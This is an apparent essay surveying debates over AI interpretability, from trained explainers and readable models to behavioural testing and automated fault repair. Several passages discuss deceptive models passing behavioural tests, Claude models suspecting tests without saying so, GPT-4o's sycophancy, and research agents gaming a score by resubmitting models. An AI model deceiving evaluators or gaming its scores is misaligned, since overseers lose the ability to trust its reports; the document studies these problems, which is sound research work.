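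One reply to the critic is that a tool's complexity doesn't determine whether its claims can be tested. The person who made this reply had studied a very small language model by reading its parameters directly, which is about as simple as a method can be. The model seemed, from its parameters, to have learned to match quotation marks and brackets. A few test sentences indicated that both conclusions were wrong. With brackets, for example, the model attended to the latest one without tracking how deeply they were nested. An NLA is a more complex tool, but it can produce a claim that is easy to test, such as that the next line will end in "rabbit".

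The reply seems right about tested claims, since how a claim was produced matters little once someone has tested it. The critic still has a point about untested claims, because a tool that can write any sentence can write many false ones. But even then, the tool's complexity is only a crude guide to how far to trust a claim. The same NLA was right about themes more than twice as often as about details, so a user who knows these rates can trust its claims about themes more than its claims about details.

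The two sides are closest on the hardest cases. The person who replied concedes that claims about a model scheming or hiding its abilities may not yield testable predictions, and that complexity may then have to be the guide. Šekrst and Geld similarly object that treating explanations as hypotheses works for ordinary behaviour, where other checks exist, but that there may be no way to confirm a hypothesis about hidden aims in a deployed model.

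They propose that NLA reports separate the part of an explanation that identifies the activation from the part about what the activation does, and mark the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. They would also treat the rate of false claims about the input as a lower bound on the rate of false claims about the model's reasoning. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that the bound holds, and claims that are harder to check aren't necessarily false more often.

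Their easiest suggestion is to edit the doubtful part of an explanation and run it through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, it does not support that part. If it changes, researchers can push the target model in the corresponding direction and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation implies. The reward experiment used this method, and its result could still be interpreted in two ways.

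## Whether a different method would explain the models better

Someone who considers trained explainers unreliable could instead build a system that people can understand from the start, study trained networks the way biologists study organisms, or judge a model only by what it does in tests. If none of these works better, the argument against trained explainers is a reason to check their output but not to stop using them.

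### Building instead of deciphering

In October 2022, Krueger used an analogy to argue for building AI systems from designed parts. He imagines someone who wants a safe vehicle and has a broken-down car and a healthy elephant. She can replace the car's bad parts, or she can tinker with the elephant until it behaves safely and predictably. The elephant stands for a trained neural network, which works although nobody designed its insides. The car stands for a system that people assemble from separate modules, using explicit probabilities and formal proofs, an approach Krueger associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

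Krueger's argument uses two claims about AI systems with human-level general ability. *Weak tractability* means that people could fully understand such a system if they had the right instructions and tools. *Strong tractability* means that people could build an understandable one without losing much performance. If strong tractability is true, simple principles must underlie intelligent behaviour. Researchers already have ideas about these principles from earlier AI work, and Krueger saw no reason why extracting them from a network would be easier than building them in. If there are no such principles, he wouldn't expect studying networks to lead to safe and competitive systems either. He wrote the post in about an hour and called the argument handwavy. He also suspected that even weak tractability is false, in which case neither approach would give full understanding.

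John Wentworth replied that people don't have a broken car but something more like two toddlers in a car costume making engine noises. He said they study the elephant to learn the mechanics and chemistry that a real engine would need. Krueger answered that this makes interpretability harder too, because people would have to learn those principles from its tools.

Wentworth also pointed out that a system with readable parts can depend on an unreadable one. Suppose one module of a self-driving car reports "pedestrian" and another follows a written rule about pedestrians. The rule is clear, but if a trained network produces the report from camera images, someone has to find out whether the network is detecting pedestrians or just upright shapes near a road. Krueger thought a better theory of training might provide assurance about what the network detects without anyone deciphering it, though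 he wasn't sure it would provide enough.

Other replies questioned how much understanding anyone needs. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on interpretability at Redwood Research, said that people can get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger agreed but doubted the evidence would be strong. Greenblatt is clearly right about simpler faults, such as when the chest X-ray networks used the radiographers' letters.

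Neel Nanda said people might understand every piece of a network and how the pieces combine, yet be unable to work out for themselves which pieces to make. Similarly, many people can follow a mathematical proof they could never have found. If networks are like this, deciphering one would be easier than designing its equivalent. Krueger objected that researchers don't get the equivalent of the proof from training alone, because they still have to extract it from the network. His follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, adds that this sort of argument probably assumes people will reliably recognise a good interpretation. The experiments on tiny XOR networks give some reason to doubt that, since tens of thousands of rival explanations of one network passed the same tests.

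Koen Holtman, who compared networks to an amateur's much-tweaked program, sided with Krueger. He said that software engineers who care about provable safety gave up long ago on proving that existing tangled code is safe, and instead design programs to have the safety properties from the beginning. But those engineers know how to rewrite the program properly. A commenter called LawrenceC pointed out that nobody knew how to write a program by hand that did what the language model GPT-3 could do. He also conceded that interpretability researchers had not yet fully extracted from a large network any algorithm that people couldn't have written more easily themselves.

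Designing a large system doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. One reader of the follow-up noted that a big program can have a proper comment on every part and still contain bugs and interactions that its engineers never intended. Another comment said in reply that the main obstacle for either approach is people's ability to comprehend an explanation of something so complex. If so, giving up machine learning would not by itself make these systems understandable.

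### Models simple enough to read

Krueger was thinking of future systems, but Cynthia Rudin gives similar advice about models already in use. When a decision has serious consequences, she thinks people should use a model simple enough to read rather than an opaque one with an explanation added afterwards. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, quote her complaint that explanation methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing".

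Her advice depends on simple models being accurate enough. The 2018 credit-risk competition shows that they sometimes are, but it was a single competition.

People can also read a model without understanding it, as the Airbnb experiment and Lipton's flu example showed. But a readable model is its own explanation, so nobody has to ask whether the explanation is faithful, as they would with a post-hoc one. Readers may still misinterpret the model, but they can check their interpretation by doing the calculation.

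This advantage doesn't extend to language models, because nobody has one short enough to read. A loan model can give income a fixed number of points, but in a language model the effect of a word depends on the words around it. To make networks somewhat easier to read, Kästner and Crook suggest keeping parts of them linear where this doesn't hurt performance much. Concept bottleneck models go further by using labelled concepts, but Lee and colleagues gave them a "no" for prediction.

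However, people also use language models for tasks that don't require one. If a bank uses a language model to decide on loan applications, the best response to worries about opacity may be to replace the model with a scorecard. Rudin's advice applies to that choice of method, even though it offers no way to build a readable chatbot.

### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook accept that people will keep using opaque networks, and think researchers should study them with strategies from the life sciences. Biologists break an activity down into smaller functions (*decomposition*), find the parts that carry them out (*localisation*), and sometimes put the parts back together to see whether they work as expected (*recomposition*).

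One example is CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. A saliency map might have highlighted the label, but it would not have explained why the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to images and to written text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other objects.

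Their main case is the study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah and colleagues:

1. They generated the images that most strongly activated each neuron in the early layers, and sorted the neurons into families, such as those that respond to lines or to curves.
2. They traced the connections of the curve neurons back towards the input. Small edge filters combine into rough lines, these combine into lines and early curves, and those combine into curves.
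3. They considered a rival explanation, that the neurons respond to particular curved objects. Artificial curves with different colours and fillings activated the neurons just as well, which counted against it.
4. They built a network with the same structure by setting its weights by hand, and showed both networks the same images. The responses were very similar.

The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, yet Olah and colleagues could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Kästner and Crook regard the last step, building a copy by hand, as a severe test, one the explanation would probably have failed if it were wrong. A hand-built copy that gives similar responses is by itself only a high-fidelity surrogate, but it is stronger evidence here because the researchers had already traced the same structure in the real network's weights.

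The case is impressive, but it covers a small part of one network, and people already had a concept of curves. They could also build a curve detector by hand, but they probably couldn't do the same for whatever makes a language model deceive someone.

This approach still uses machine learning. Kästner and Crook include sparse autoencoders among its tools, and say it is distinguished by how researchers combine tools with scientific reasoning. They want researchers to support each claim with several kinds of evidence and deliberately try to rule out other explanations. The proposal therefore answers the argument from research practice by changing the practice while keeping the shared technique.

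Critics may object that biologists don't understand the brain either. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are easier to study because researchers know every weight and can run any experiment with perfect precision. But Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with their simulated microprocessor, and neuroscientists' methods still gave them misleading results. Complete access makes an explanation easy to test, but researchers still have to think of the right test.

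The work is also slow, and Kästner and Crook admit that it takes more money and labour than applying a standard explanation method. They hope that findings about one network will carry over to others, and they mention automating parts of the research. If trained explainers do the automated parts, the original worry about relying on them applies again.

### Relying on behaviour

Christopher Potts works on interpretability and hopes it will succeed. But in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would form large teams of people and AI systems to look for weaknesses in its behaviour, and would base his near-term assessments on what they found. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise and the situations become more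 adversarial.

Potts's example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit, but people did look for the causes through what Potts calls free-form analysis. The case shows that engineers can sometimes fix a problem without finding its mechanism, but not that explanations are unnecessary.

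A common argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model could pass every behavioural test, but that disguising its internal processing would be much harder. An interpretability researcher who used to accept this argument now thinks it applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability. Interpretability tools miss things too, and when they find no deception, nobody knows how much of the model they need to have explained for that result to be reassuring. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that the tools can't read. The researcher doubts that any current approach will be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, and recommends combining imperfect approaches.

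Combining two methods can be useful even if one is clearly worse than the other. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20 of 100 deceptive models and an internal test misses 40. If their errors are independent, only about 8 models will pass both. But if the internal test misses every model that the behavioural test misses, it catches no additional models, and 20 will pass both.

The same standard should apply to behavioural tests. People can make these tests harder to fool, for example by asking several copies of a model the same question when the copies can't coordinate their answers. But a model that suspects it is being tested may still behave better than it otherwise would. Some of the evidence that Claude models suspect tests without saying so comes from natural language autoencoders, which are trained explainers. So someone who relies on behavioural tests may still need an explainer to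 find the tests' flaws.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats the contrast between the two approaches as misleading. Success on a test doesn't reveal which algorithm a model uses, but unusual cases and patterns of failure can narrow the possibilities. For instance, a model that has memorised sums should fail on numbers longer than any in its training data, while one that has learned to carry digits might not. Conversely, finding a component inside a network explains little until someone shows what it contributes to the output.

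Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists may study cells, organs or whole animals, and the best choice depends on what they want to know. That is a good reason to accept several explanations of the same network, provided each correctly predicts what happens when the parts it describes are changed.

### Whether people could understand the answer

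All of this assumes that the network contains something people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Some of the concepts that a machine uses but people don't understand are merely unfamiliar, and people could learn them from a good explanation. Others, which they call *alien concepts*, might be impossible to translate into human terms. If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, people can't understand how it works.

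Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their conjecture the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. These systems must fall within some "explanatory complexity class" and have "implicit explanatory knowledge", which roughly means that they have learned structure they can apply to new cases rather than memorised answers. The idea comes from computing, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps minds of a certain kind can likewise explain one another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the class undefined and offer no argument that the principle is true. They ask other researchers to make it precise and then prove it.

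They present the weak form as a precondition for *mechanistic interpretability*, the search for causal mechanisms inside networks. But every approach that aims at human understanding needs something like it:

- Kästner and Crook's approach needs the principle to hold for the networks that people already have.
- Krueger's approach needs less in one respect, since it is enough if *some* system with the required abilities is understandable. In another respect it needs more, because people must be able to find the design.
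- Rudin's needs an accurate rule for the task that is short enough to read.
- A tester can record passes and failures without any such assumption. But if she wants to understand how the model will behave in situations she hasn't tested, its behaviour must follow some pattern that she can grasp.

Trained explainers also depend on the principle, and its failure could be especially hard to notice with them. A language model that describes activations in English would have no word for an alien concept, so it might use the nearest English word, and the reader couldn't tell.

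There is some reason for optimism. A network that handles new cases well has presumably picked up regularities, so a description of what it does can be shorter than a list of all its outputs. Kästner and Crook add that scientists have always invented new concepts when they lacked the ones they needed. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, compressing a computer file also makes it shorter without making its contents easier to understand. Krueger suggests that some abstract concepts, such as fairness, may have no crisp core to extract. Successes such as the curve detectors don't settle the question, because researchers tend to report the parts of a network they managed to understand.

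Even a proof of the principle might not help much in practice. Its strong form allows people as much time as they need, good explanations and memory aids, so someone with a week to decide whether to release a model could accept the principle and still have no explanation she can use. Even if the principle is false, some questions may still have simple answers, such as whether a lending model uses postcodes.

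### Who has to understand

The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. It seems that a human must have this understanding, but she might not need to know how the system works internally. Most people trust technology because they believe that someone, somewhere, understands it deeply, as Kästner and Crook note, but whatever understands an AI system that deeply might not be a person.

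In the discussion of Krueger's post, LawrenceC suggested that interpretability could help weaker AI systems understand a more powerful one. Scott Emmons objected that humans still could not interpret the result, so this would not solve the problem of interpretability. Nanda thought the disagreement was partly about terminology. He would count it as a success if people partly understood a system and used weaker AI systems to understand the rest, as long as this was enough to make aligned systems, meaning ones that do what people intend.

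Nanda and Emmons are each right about a different goal. Nanda's arrangement could make a system safe without any person understanding the whole explanation, but it wouldn't give people the understanding Emmons is asking for. Someone who can only pass on the weaker system's answers is in much the same position as someone who has a copy of the target model and can say what it will do but not why.

Nanda's arrangement also depends on the weaker system being reliable, which raises Hankins's worry about opaque explainers again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect errors even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train them on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that human reviewers miss. The systems may also make mistakes unlike any that people make, or use arguments that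 nobody can follow.

Copies of one model share their parameters and training data, so their errors are likely to coincide. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is safe. Together, the papers would be very reassuring if they were independent, but they may provide little more evidence than one if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. In most sciences, later results eventually expose such a mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that people would release a dangerous system before that happened.

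### Repairing a fault without explaining it

It may be possible to remove a fault without understanding it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would correct ten kinds of fault in models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the faulty models in the main experiments were small open ones. Five agents at a time worked on each fault. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model with it for about half an hour and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

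For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. This share is (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the original model's result, *s* is the retrained model's and 1 is a perfect result. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 achieves half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that achieved 90 per cent on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

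For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the researchers had kept from the agents. The improvements mostly persisted in longer simulated conversations and on larger models. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85 per cent of the possible improvement and human researchers 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each figure for the agents is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

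This procedure didn't require an explanation of the fault. Before each attempt, the agent had to write a short paper on what the training would do and the motivation for it, but the paper didn't have to identify what inside the model produced the deception. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that it had written itself, which can be done without knowing why it agrees with people. Jailbreaks were a partial exception, where an explanation of the model's insides did help, because the methods included editing a direction in the activations that earlier researchers had found to control refusal.

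The agents worked by trying repairs and scoring the results, a practice that seems unreliable for choosing explanations. It works better for repairs because researchers can test directly whether the model still misbehaves, using questions the agents have never been given. Even so, the score had to be broad, because the improvement didn't generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

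The method can't repair a fault that nobody has learned to measure, and Chen and colleagues say it is likely to fail first on unknown and rare faults. They didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training. An explanation can help developers both find a fault and remove its source. The developers of Claude Opus 4.6 could probably have trained the early version to stop answering in Russian without knowing why it did so. But the explanations led them to the half-translated training examples, which they could then correct before training another model.
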